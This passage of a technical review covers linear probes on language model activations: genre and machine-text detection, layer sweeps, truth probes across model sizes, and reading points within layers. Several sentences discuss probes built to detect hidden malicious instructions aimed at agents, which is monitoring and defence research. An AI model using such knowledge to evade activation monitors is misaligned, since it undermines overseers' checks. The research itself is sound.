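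The class sizes are also a problem, because the collection has 33 times as many news reports (6,992) as instructional pages (214). Laippala and colleagues counted 837 how-to pages and 126 recipes among the CORE pages with high agreement, so the shortage must come from how the genre study selected or merged its pages. With a 20% test set, about 43 instructional pages determine an eighth of the macro F1. A probe that missed all of them would still have a macro F1 of 0.71 if its F1 averaged 0.81 on the other seven classes.

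Word counts provide a baseline for judging probes. Laippala and colleagues trained linear support vector machines on word counts to distinguish 26 narrow registers. Like a linear probe, these machines classify a text by a weighted sum.

| Input to the classifier | Average F1 on 26 registers |
|---|---|
| Words | 0.708 |
| Grammatical tags | 0.599 |
| Words and grammatical tags | 0.745 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the probes' 0.71. Telling 26 registers apart is harder than telling eight classes apart, but this test used only pages that most annotators agreed on, and its average gave more weight to the larger registers, which are usually easier. We therefore can't tell from these figures which method would score higher on the same pages. Given these results, though, a score of 0.71 on CORE is no evidence that Mistral's activations hold more information about genre than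 the words on the page.

The word-based classifiers relied partly on topic. Laippala and colleagues retrained their best classifier on 100 different samples of the corpus and recorded the 50 most important features for each register. For news, many grammatical features and words for functions typical of reporting appeared every time. But "uk" also appeared in 84 of the samples and "argentina" in 78, though neither word has anything to do with what makes a text a news report. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Petrenz and Webber changed the mix of topics in the test data, and several well-regarded genre classifiers did considerably worse.

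The eight-class version of CORE puts sports reports and news reports in separate classes, although they differ mainly in topic. A probe can therefore tell them apart using topic alone.

### What AUROC would add

F1 depends on how rare a class is, while AUROC does not. To see how much this matters for CORE, suppose each class has its own probe, which separates it from all the others with an AUROC of 0.95, and that scores for texts inside and outside the class follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows the F1 at the best threshold.

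| Class in CORE | Pages | Share | Best F1 at an AUROC of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 6,992 | 30.0% | 0.82 |
| Informational | 5,917 | 25.4% | 0.80 |
| Opinion | 4,594 | 19.7% | 0.77 |
| Sports report | 1,975 | 8.5% | 0.67 |
| Personal blog | 1,849 | 7.9% | 0.67 |
| Persuasion | 950 | 4.1% | 0.59 |
| Discussion | 832 | 3.6% | 0.57 |
| Instructional | 214 | 0.9% | 0.41 |

The average of the last column is 0.66. By the same calculation, the reported macro F1 of 0.71 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.96 in every class. In the model-written collection, which has fewer classes of more even size, that AUROC would give a macro F1 of about 0.80. So perhaps a third of the gap between 0.71 and 0.98 comes from the number and size of the classes, and the rest from pages that are harder to classify, doubtful labels and whatever help the probes got from sibling chunks. This estimate is rough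 because a real genre classifier picks one class per page and its scores need not follow bell curves.

AUROCs for individual pairs of classes, as in Hand and Till's measure, would be more useful still, because they would show whether the errors come from a few overlapping classes, perhaps opinion and persuasion. If instructional pages ranked well against every other class but had a low F1, the activations would contain the information, and a better threshold or more training pages might fix the problem. AUROC would not expose the leak between training and test chunks, though, because a probe that recognises Archimedes would also rank his paragraphs correctly.

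### Genre and authorship in novels

Literary research offers a cleaner test of whether genre carries over from one text to another. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, split 30 novels by 30 authors into sentences of 20 to 50 words and tested whether models could identify the genre of each sentence. The collection had six novels each of fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. They tested authorship on a second collection of 81 novels by 27 authors. In both tests, they withheld one novel per genre or author from training.

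Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned the models to write out the name of the genre or author. Unlike probing, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The two best models were Llama-3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, a Google model with separate parts for reading and writing. Both classified over 70% of sentences correctly by genre and over 50% by author, compared with 20% and 4% for guessing.

On the withheld novels, however, the two models identified the genre only roughly 50% of the time, about 2.5 times the rate expected from guessing, and the author roughly 24% of the time, about 6.5 times that rate. Every method tested, including two based on word counts, did worse on withheld novels than on unseen sentences from familiar ones. Some of the apparent ability to recognize genre therefore comes from recognizing particular books. The same may well be true of the model-written chunks, where each answer is the equivalent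 of a novel.

Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3 identified the right genre for 57% of sentences and Flan-T5 XL for 44% when the prompt listed the five options. Llama-3 may have identified some of the books, since it could also name the author of 42% of the sentences. Flan-T5 XL could do so for only 0.2%, so its 44% is better evidence of a general ability to identify genre. Its activations must carry some information about genre, and a linear probe might find it, but Hicke and Mimno did not train one.

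They examined the fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL with three methods. They estimated how much each input word contributed to the answer, measured the attention weight on each word when the model produced the answer, and compared the vectors that the original model computes for the same word in different classes. They did not do this for Llama-3 because the compressed version they used does not expose the necessary values. They also altered the test sentences to see which changes reduced performance the most.

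They conclude that style is easier to characterise, though not necessarily easier to detect, for authors than for genres. Removing capital letters and punctuation slightly lowered the models' accuracy on authors but made hardly any difference for genres. Flan-T5 XL was also more accurate on authors who used words in unusual ways, with a correlation of −0.57 between accuracy and the similarity of an author's word vectors to the collection's average. They found no such relationship for genres. They explain that a genre contains the work of many authors, whose small individual habits average out, leaving broader tendencies in topic.

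The explanation is sensible, but the comparison of correlations supports it only weakly. The authorship result is based on 27 authors, and the genre result on only five genres. With five points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the usual level, so a relationship as strong as the one for authors would most likely have been missed.

The genres also differ in period. All six historical novels in the collection date from 1845 to 1881, and all the mysteries from 1887 or later. A model could separate these two genres by how old-fashioned the prose sounds. Hicke and Mimno acknowledge this but don't regard it as a flaw, since genres were popular at different times.

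One of their results suggests that Flan-T5 XL relied on word order, not just word counts. When they shuffled the words in each test sentence, the model did worse than a word-count classifier on both genre and authorship. However, shuffled sentences are also unlike the fine-tuning data, which may explain some of the drop.

### Human or machine?

Like genre, the difference between human and machine writing concerns the style of the whole text rather than a few telltale words. It is easier to label, because the source of each text is on record and no annotator has to judge it. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3-8B to detect machine-generated text and compared them with 16 existing detectors in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*.

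They took the last token's activation at every layer and used PCA to project its 4,096 numbers onto the 100 directions with the most variation. They then fitted a logistic regression at each layer, scaled its weight vector to length one, and averaged the scores over all layers. PCA mainly saves computation. Without it, the AUROC was nearly the same in most tests and up to 0.016 higher on the hardest benchmark.

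The tests used four benchmarks, each with four subsets that differ in one respect: source, language, the model that wrote the text, or the writing task. Each subset supplied 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts, half of them written by people. When the training and test texts came from the same subset, the averaged probe's AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. To see how the probe handled unfamiliar text, Quaremba and colleagues trained it on one subset and tested it on another from the same benchmark.

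| What changed between training and test | Average AUROC, by test subset |
|---|---|
| Source (such as Reddit to scientific abstracts) | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Language (such as Russian to Chinese) | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Model that wrote the text | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Writing task (such as summary to style transfer) | 0.81 to 0.95 |

Across the 16 test subsets, the averaged probe beat the best of four strong competitors by 0.4 to 11.9 AUROC points (a point is 0.01), with an average gain of 5.7. The abstract gives the improvement over other detectors on unfamiliar text as 11 points, which is near the top of that range. The largest gains came from changes of writing task, on which the competitors did badly. The average gain is still considerable for such a simple method.

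The linear probes also needed little data, coming close to their best AUROC on familiar text with only 10 to 100 labelled texts. In the main version of this experiment, Quaremba and colleagues first fitted PCA to all 1,500 training texts, without their labels, so they repeated the experiment without PCA and saw the same pattern. Small neural networks did worse than the linear probes, and did worse the more layers they had.

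Very short texts were harder to classify. In a test on scientific abstracts, the averaged probe's AUROC was 0.85 with 25 characters of text and 0.97 with 125. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller language model often used for classification, did slightly better with 25 characters, at 0.87.

The probe's score also rose with the amount of AI editing in texts that people had written and a model had then revised, although every training label was yes or no. Many web pages mix genres, and a page that is half news and half opinion might get intermediate scores from the genre probes for both, which would describe it better than a single label does. A researcher could check this on CORE by comparing the scores with the four annotators' votes.

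Quaremba and colleagues attribute the good transfer to a shared direction for machine-written text. At layer 16, the directions they fitted on different subsets were very similar within a benchmark and moderately similar between benchmarks. But a benchmark's makers also collected and prepared its subsets in the same way, so a probe could transfer by detecting traces of that process. Training on one benchmark and testing on another would be a harder test, and the lower similarity between benchmarks suggests that AUROC would drop.

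## Which layers are easiest to read?

Quaremba and colleagues averaged their probes' scores over every layer, but most researchers read a single layer. Choosing a poor layer can lower AUROC by nearly 0.1, almost as much as choosing a poor fitting method. Researchers usually choose the layer with a layer sweep, fitting a probe at every layer and comparing the scores.

### Running a sweep and reading the curve

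The researcher runs the model once on each text and stores the activation of the same token after every layer. They fit a separate probe at each layer, using the same training texts and settings. They then score all the probes on the same held-out texts and plot AUROC against depth. For Gemma 2 2B this takes 26 probes, or 27 if the embedding is included.

Each layer needs its own probe because a concept's direction changes with depth. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) computed the difference-in-means direction for social media posts about self-harm at every layer of four small models. The cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.76 to 0.92 between neighbouring layers but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of a model.

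Many curves rise through the early layers, level off, and fall towards the end. A rise means that either attention has brought information from other tokens to the one the probe reads, or the model has made information already there easier to pick up with a weighted sum. The curve starts at chance (0.5) if the probe reads a formatting marker that ends every prompt, but it may start well above that if the probe reads a word's own token or an average over all tokens.

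The exact position of the peak on the plateau means little. One layer changes the running sum only slightly, so neighbouring layers have similar scores and which one scores highest is partly luck. A plateau near an AUROC of 1 is even less informative, because a harder test might reveal differences between the layers. A decline shows that a linear probe works less well on the activations, but the information may still be there in another form.

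*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations* (2025) supports comparing models by percentage depth. In 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, layers at similar relative depths had similar activations, and the pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. Some benchmarks sample few depths. *AxBench*, for example, tests only two layers per model, which is too few to show where probe performance peaks.

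### Surface first, meaning later

Earlier work on models such as BERT and GPT-2 found a hierarchy across layers, from surface features through syntax to meaning. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, attribute this finding to Tenney and colleagues (2019) and others. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) still describes this order for large language models, but adds that it varies with the architecture and the method of analysis.

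In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly all of the 32 tasks they tested. Many people had long assumed that the last layer would be the best one to read, since meaning would come last. The tasks use a model's activations as a summary of a text, and include classification, clustering and reranking. The models included transformers such as Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, as well as Mamba, which has no attention. The average gain over the last layer was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

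These results only partly apply to probes. Clustering and reranking compare distances between activations, so irrelevant variation affects their results. A trained probe can give irrelevant directions zero weight, so it might do well at a layer where clustering fails. The comparison also uses the best of many layers on one side and a single fixed layer on the other, which favours the best of many even when all layers are equally good. That bias is unlikely to explain a gain of 16 points, but it could explain some of the smaller gains.

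### Truth in seven sizes of one model

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, ran a cleaner test on the seven sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained a logistic regression probe to tell true statements from false ones, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" from the same sentence with "Marine Corps". The statements in each pair differ only in the answer, and the test statements use relations that do not occur in training, so a probe can't succeed by learning which answers are common for one kind of question. The probe's input was the activations at the last token of the prompt, a formatting marker, and its training set had 100,000 labels.

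| Model | Best layer | Depth | AUROC lost at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7B | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14B | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32B | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72B | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

Probes on the first layer performed close to chance at every model size, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.60. The last layer was never the best. Wu and Wei's standard test set has 36,000 statements, so luck in picking a layer should change the AUROC by no more than a few thousandths.

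In the last column, the choice of layer appears to matter little for large models, partly because their probes have small errors to begin with. Wu and Wei measure a probe's error as $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$. With a million labels, the last-token probe has an error of about 0.26 on the smallest model and 0.06 on the largest. Reading the last layer increases both errors by roughly 30%.

Model size itself makes a large difference. With enough labels, the error follows a power law,

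$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. For the last-token probe on Qwen2.5, doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 0.82. In four other model families the factor ranges from 0.72 for Qwen3.5 to 0.96 for Ministral-3, where a larger model barely helps. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so a researcher has more to choose from, but this doesn't explain the trend. Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models that differ in size but have the same number of layers, on six tasks, and the larger model had the lower error in all 18 comparisons.

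Larger models also need fewer labels. With $D$ labels, the error is approximately

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \left(0.5 - E(N)\right)\frac{B^g}{B^g + (D\sqrt{N})^g}$$

where $B$ and $g$ are constants fitted for each family. With no labels the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, which is chance. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks to zero and the error approaches $E(N)$. By this formula, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get equally far from chance towards its own limit. The measured differences are even larger. The 0.5B model covers half the distance with about 1,800 labels, the 72B model with about 15. A sweep with a few hundred labels may therefore give a small model a low, flat curve simply because none of its probes has had enough data.

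### Other properties peak elsewhere

The range of 64 to 80% holds for one property in one family of models, and the results for word form are quite different. Li and Subramani probed 25 models in up to six languages for two properties of a word: its lemma, which "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share. A linear classifier's accuracy on the lemma was 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers and then declined steadily. The steepest fall among the English models was from 0.9 to 0.3. In most languages, accuracy on inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer, which is too close to the maximum to show whether some layers are easier to read than others.

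The lemma result fits the older view that surface features appear in the early layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more complicated pattern. Its probes for token identity did best in the earliest layers and worse in the middle, then partly recovered before declining again near the end.

Some accuracy curves have two peaks because they combine two signals. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models questions such as what the last letter of "cat" is, and probed for the answer at the final token of the prompt. Accuracy had a small peak at about 10% depth, similar in every model, and rose again after 50%, much further in the larger models. The early peak may come from attention copying the word's spelling to the next token. The later rise mostly disappeared when the prompt asked for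 a different property of the word, so it depended on the question. A researcher who reported only each model's best layer might compare the early signal in a small model with the late signal in a large one.

The self-harm posts are an exception to the rule that the last layer is a bad choice. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros tested four models on two datasets, and the best layer was the last one in six of the eight combinations and the next to last in the other two. The fitting method may partly explain this. They used the same penalty at every layer and did not rescale the activations, which usually grow with depth. Larger activations need smaller weights, so the penalty usually has less effect at later layers. The best layer also depended on the method. In one Llama model, the classes were furthest apart along the difference-in-means direction at layer 14 of 28, while logistic regression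 kept improving until layer 27.

The best layer for a probe can differ even between models of the same family. Dong and colleagues' probe for hidden malicious instructions worked best at 6% depth in Qwen3.5-9B, but at 29% in the 2B model and 28% in the 27B model. The best layer was at 49% depth in GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and deeper still in the other four models they tested.

Task categories could be a useful middle case between single words and whole genres. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Bouwens compared layers in four instruction-tuned models using prompts from 16 categories. Some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable in earlier layers than others. In one model, Mistral-7B, accuracy fell in the late layers.

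The study had only 215 prompts, about 13 per category, so a single misclassified prompt can move a category's accuracy by several points. Bouwens calculates that a comparison of two models' category orders had an 80% chance of detecting agreement only if the true rank correlation was about 0.65 or higher. Preprocessing mattered even more. The main analysis standardised each number in the activations. Using raw activations instead gave an order that correlated with the original at only 0.287, and scaling every activation to length one reduced this to 0.101. Bouwens therefore reports only broad early, middle and late phases. The data support the claim that categories become readable at different layers, but provide little support for any particular order. Navigation prompts might also be readable early simply because they contain words such as "north" and "left".

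| Property | Where a linear probe reads it best | Models | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma of a word | First layers | 25 | Li and Subramani |
| Inflection of a word | Nearly the same everywhere | 25 | Li and Subramani |
| Last letter, when asked for | Small peak near 10%, second rise after 50% | 16 | Acharya and colleagues |
| Hidden malicious instruction | From 6% to late layers, depending on the model | 8 | Dong and colleagues |
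| Truth of a statement | 64 to 80% | 7 | Wu and Wei |
| Self-harm | Last or next-to-last layer | 4 | Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros |
| Task category | Differs by category, order uncertain | 4 | Bouwens |
| Genre | Rises with depth | 1 | Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues |

The older picture still holds for word identity, which is easiest to read in early layers, and for truth, which is easiest to read in later ones. For properties in between, the layer where a property is easiest to read is a poor guide to how abstract it is. The studies also probed different tokens and fitted their probes differently, so some of the variation in the table comes from the methods.

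### Why scores fall near the end

The most common explanation is that the last layers prepare the next token and no longer need much of what the model has computed about the text. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the training objective. Experiments in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) support the first part of this explanation, showing that models move from processing context to forming a prediction. In late layers, the angle between two activations reflected how similar the model's predictions were, and interventions on these activations could selectively control the prediction. Testing whether this shift makes truth harder to read would require an experiment that prevents the shift and then measures the probes again. The letter questions fit the explanation, because the property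 being probed is the next token itself and accuracy rises in late layers.

Another possibility is that the information stays but is no longer linear. Li and Subramani tested this for lemmas by training small neural networks on the same activations. The networks were more accurate than the linear classifiers and declined less with depth, so some of the information the linear classifiers missed was still there in nonlinear form. Part of the gap may have other causes, because a network can compute part of the answer itself and the linear classifier used the same penalty at every layer. For truth, one could train a network at the last layer and see whether it recovers the missing 0.018 to 0.085.

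Too few labels could also cause a decline if late activations are noisier and so need more data. This is unlikely for truth, because Wu and Wei's sweep used 100,000 labels to fit probes with 896 to 8,192 weights.

Another explanation, which none of these studies tests directly, is that an early contribution to the residual stream becomes small compared with what later layers add. A linear probe can cancel the part of these additions that it can predict from other numbers in the activation, but the rest remains as noise.

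Software can also affect the last point of a curve. Acharya and colleagues note that for models like these, a widely used Hugging Face library returns the last layer's activation after the final normalisation, but the other layers' activations without it. A sudden jump or drop at the end may therefore come from the normalisation rather than the last layer itself. The normalisation can't explain the whole decline for truth, since the error starts rising after the best layer, which is at least eight layers before the end.

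### The best of many layers

A researcher who tests probes at 32 layers and reports the highest score will usually report too high a number. Suppose all 32 probes have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test set has 100 positives and 100 negatives. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best of the 32 would average 0.86. But the layers share the same test texts and have similar activations, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the best would average about 0.83. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives at the same correlation, the excess would shrink to about 0.01.

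The bias can also distort comparisons. It raises scores more for deep models than for shallow ones, because deep models have more layers to choose from. It also raises scores more for rare concepts than for common ones, because rare concepts have smaller, noisier test sets.

Dong and colleagues say they chose which layer to report for each model by its AUROC on their strictest test set. For GLM-5.2, this set has 22,691 examples, so the sampling error from individual examples is tiny. But the examples come from only 16 combinations of attack, task environment and agent instruction, and a different layer may work best on new combinations. For real use, they recommend choosing the layer on a small separate set.

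With plenty of data, the remedy is the same as for a probe's penalty: choose the layer on a validation set and report its score on a separate test set. Acharya and colleagues had only 800 examples per task and used a method that needs no separate validation set:

1. Divide the words into three groups, so that no word is in both the training and the test data.
2. At each of 12 layers, train a probe on two groups and test it on the third, until every group has been the test group once.
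3. To score the first group, find the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two groups, and take that layer's accuracy on the first group.
4. Do the same for the other two groups and average the three results.

An invented example with three layers shows the effect.

| Layer | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.807 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.830 |
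| 30 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.820 |

The usual method, which picks the best layer on the test data, would report 0.830, for layer 20. Held-out selection picks the layer that scores best on two groups and tests it on the third. This selects layer 30 when group A is the test group, with a score of 0.81, and layer 20 for groups B and C, with scores of 0.82 and 0.81. The average is 0.813, so picking the layer on the test data added about 0.017. Much of layer 20's lead came from a lucky score on group A, which isn't used to choose the layer when group A is the test group.

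In the study, the bias ranged from 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy across the tasks and was no larger in deeper models. That is too small to matter for the 0.085 loss on the 1.5B model, but its upper end is about as large as the 0.018 loss on the 72B model. The estimate may also be slightly low because, as Acharya and colleagues point out, the selection is not fully separate from the test. The probes used to choose a layer for group A were partly trained on group A. Avoiding this would require repeating the whole sweep inside groups B and C, which multiplies the number of probes.

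Choosing a depth, such as 60%, before looking at any results avoids the bias. The probe scores lower when the property is easiest to read at another depth, and the table of properties shows how often that might happen.

### One layer, an average or all layers joined

A probe doesn't have to read a single layer. Joining the activations of all $L$ layers into one long list gives the score

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b$$

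with separate weights $w_\ell$ for each layer. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this design as an alternative to a single layer. Both kinds of averaging are special cases of it. If the researcher averages the activations, every layer gets the same weights, which makes little sense when the concept's direction turns almost to a right angle between the early and the late layers. If the researcher averages the scores of separate probes, as Quaremba and colleagues did for machine-written text, each layer keeps its own direction, and nobody has to choose a layer.

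A joined probe can also isolate what one layer added to the residual stream, which no single-layer probe can do. Its weights can subtract the previous layer's activation from that layer's, so the probe can read the contribution before later layers obscure it.

The drawback of joining layers is that the probe needs more weights. For Qwen2.5 7B, a probe needs 3,584 weights to read one layer and 100,352 to read all 28. Wu and Wei compared their last-token probe with a joined probe called CC++, which reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed token score. With 32 labels, the joined probe scored lower at every model size, by as much as 0.28 on the 72B model. It first scored higher at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, it scored 0.08 higher on the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest.

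The two probes read different tokens as well as different layers, so the extra tokens may account for some or all of the lead. In a small model, for example, attention may not have moved all the relevant information to the last token. A joined probe that reads only the last token would separate the two effects.

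## Which component and which token should a probe read?

A layer computes several different vectors for every token, so a researcher has to choose which vector a probe reads as well as which layer. The researcher also has to decide how to turn the activations of many tokens into one score for the text. Either of these decisions can affect accuracy as much as the choice of layer.

### The places to read within a layer

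Most current models normalise the residual stream twice in each layer, once before attention and once before the MLP, and a probe can read either result. The table shows one token passing through a layer of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 attention heads per layer.

| Reading point | Numbers per token | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised input to attention | 4,096 | The residual stream before the layer, rescaled |
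| Single attention head | 128 | What one head has gathered from this token and earlier ones |
| Attention output | 4,096 | The combined contribution of all 32 heads |
| Normalised input to the MLP | 4,096 | The residual stream after attention, rescaled |
| MLP neurons | 11,008 | The MLP's intermediate results |
| MLP output | 4,096 | What the MLP adds to the stream |
| Residual stream after the layer | 4,096 | The embedding plus every output so far |

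The residual stream is a sum, so a linear score on it is also a sum:

$$w \cdot h_\ell = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(w \cdot \text{Attn}_k + w \cdot \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Suppose a probe for bridges reads the residual stream after layer 20 and gives the token "Bridge" a score of 3.0. The embedding might contribute 1.2, and attention in layer 5 might contribute 1.5 by adding information from "Golden" and "Gate". The remaining components contribute 0.3 in total, including −0.1 from the MLP in layer 20. Applying the same weights to that MLP's output alone would give −0.1, even though the concept is easy to detect in the residual stream.

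A new probe fitted to the MLP's output might still work, because the MLP's input contains everything in the stream and its output can vary with the concept along some other direction. A high score from that probe doesn't show that this MLP was the first component to compute the concept. Comparing probe scores on the stream just before and just after the MLP is a better test of whether the MLP made the concept easier to read.

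The MLP output is a matrix $W_2$ times the neuron activations $a$, so a probe on the neurons can reproduce any linear probe on the output, since $w \cdot (W_2 a) = (W_2^\top w) \cdot a$. The reverse isn't true, because $W_2$ maps 11,008 neuron activations to 4,096 outputs and so discards at least 6,912 dimensions. But a probe on the neurons has more weights, so it overfits more easily when there are few labels.

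### Eight reading points in nine models

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) compared eight reading points at many depths in nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. At each point, they averaged the activations over all of a text's tokens except special markers and fitted a logistic regression.

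The two reading points that matter most here are LN2 and RC2. LN2 is the output of a layer's second normalisation step and the input to its MLP. RC2 is the residual stream at the end of the layer, after the second residual connection. The table gives the accuracy for RC2 in the last layer, the usual choice for text classification, and the gain from reading elsewhere.

| Model | RC2, last layer | RC2, 60% depth | LN2, 60% depth | Best layer and component |
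|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

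Moving from the last layer to 60% depth within the residual stream gained only 0.5 percentage points on average. Switching from RC2 to LN2 at that depth added 2.0 points. The last column is a best-case bound, because it uses the test scores to pick the best pair of layer and component for each model. Its average gain is 2.9 points, and LN2 at 60% depth achieves 86% of that.

That share is probably a little optimistic, because Odonnat and colleagues chose both LN2 and the 60% depth after seeing results for the same models and tasks. The advantage over the last layer is still unlikely to be luck, because it appears in all nine models. It is less dependable for a single task, since LN2 at 60% depth beat the baseline in 78% of the 216 combinations of model and task. The rule also doesn't hold for every transformer. In the image models the study also tested, MLP neurons were the best component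 in 65% of cases, most often in the last layer.

### What normalisation does to a score

LN2 was part of the best pair in eight of the nine language models. The eight reading points also included the same vector before normalisation, so normalisation itself must account for at least some of the advantage.

These models use a normalisation that divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g_i$:

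$$\text{norm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\text{rms}(h)}, \qquad \text{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}$$

A probe can absorb the gains into its weights, but not the division, because the divisor differs from token to token. For example, a probe with weights $(1, 0)$ gives the raw activations $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 8)$ scores of 2 and 4. Their root mean squares are 1.58 and 6.32, so with gains of 1 the normalised activations are $(1.26, 0.63)$ and $(0.63, 1.26)$, and the scores become 1.26 and 0.63. The ranking reverses because the probe now measures how large the first number is relative to the whole vector.

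Normalising activations before averaging them over tokens also changes the average. The vector $(4, 8)$ is four times as long as $(2, 1)$, so it has four times the influence on the average of the raw activations. After normalisation, both have the same influence. This may be one reason LN2 did well in a study that averaged over tokens, although the study did not isolate the effect.

Normalised inputs are also useful for studying what a part of the model works with. The MLP receives only the normalised vector, so a feature that stands out in the raw stream just because the whole vector is long won't stand out in the MLP's input.

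### Reading single neurons

There is no particular reason for a concept to line up with a single entry of the residual stream vector. A single MLP neuron is more likely to be meaningful on its own, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in 2023 with probes that could use at most $k$ neurons, for $k$ from 256 down to 1.

The hard part is choosing the neurons. There are about 170 billion ways to pick three neurons out of 10,000, which is too many to try them all. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. For small $k$, they then used an optimisation method that provably finds the best subset of the remaining neurons. For larger $k$, they fitted a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated this until $k$ were left.

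Some of the clearest single neurons responded to the kind of text in the input. One was active on French, one on code in Go and one on US patent documents. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go. These neurons didn't match human categories perfectly. Many code neurons were inactive inside comments, and the French neuron also responded to French names in non-French text.

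To see how much the models depended on a neuron that detects French, the team set its activation to zero and measured the next-token prediction loss. In the smallest model (about 12,000 neurons), removing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%. In the largest (about 524,000 neurons), the increase was only 0.2%. A neuron can therefore be an excellent detector of French even if removing it barely affects the model's predictions.

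For narrower concepts, a single neuron could seem more specific than it was. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that separated "social security" almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of the two words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three of these neurons gave a nearly perfect detector, because the unrelated phrases that activated each one did not overlap. Results like this led many researchers to treat neurons as mixing unrelated concepts and to train SAEs instead.

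Several studies from 2026 dispute that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the audits behind these numbers preliminary and notes that the results depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing.

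*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), examined a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, which a judge model used to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy, because a description as loose as "roots" would pass it but would fail if the alternatives were texts about oak trees.

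The sparsity result came from a single model. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, again allowing loss to rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because larger models have many more neurons.

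Much of the disagreement with the 2023 results arises because researchers measure different things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, accept that a neuron may respond to unrelated inputs, but they measure what it adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. That is useful for explaining the model's output, but a detector relies on what makes the neuron respond. Even if each neuron represents only one concept, a concept may be spread across many neurons. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, so a probe for "athlete" would have to combine them.

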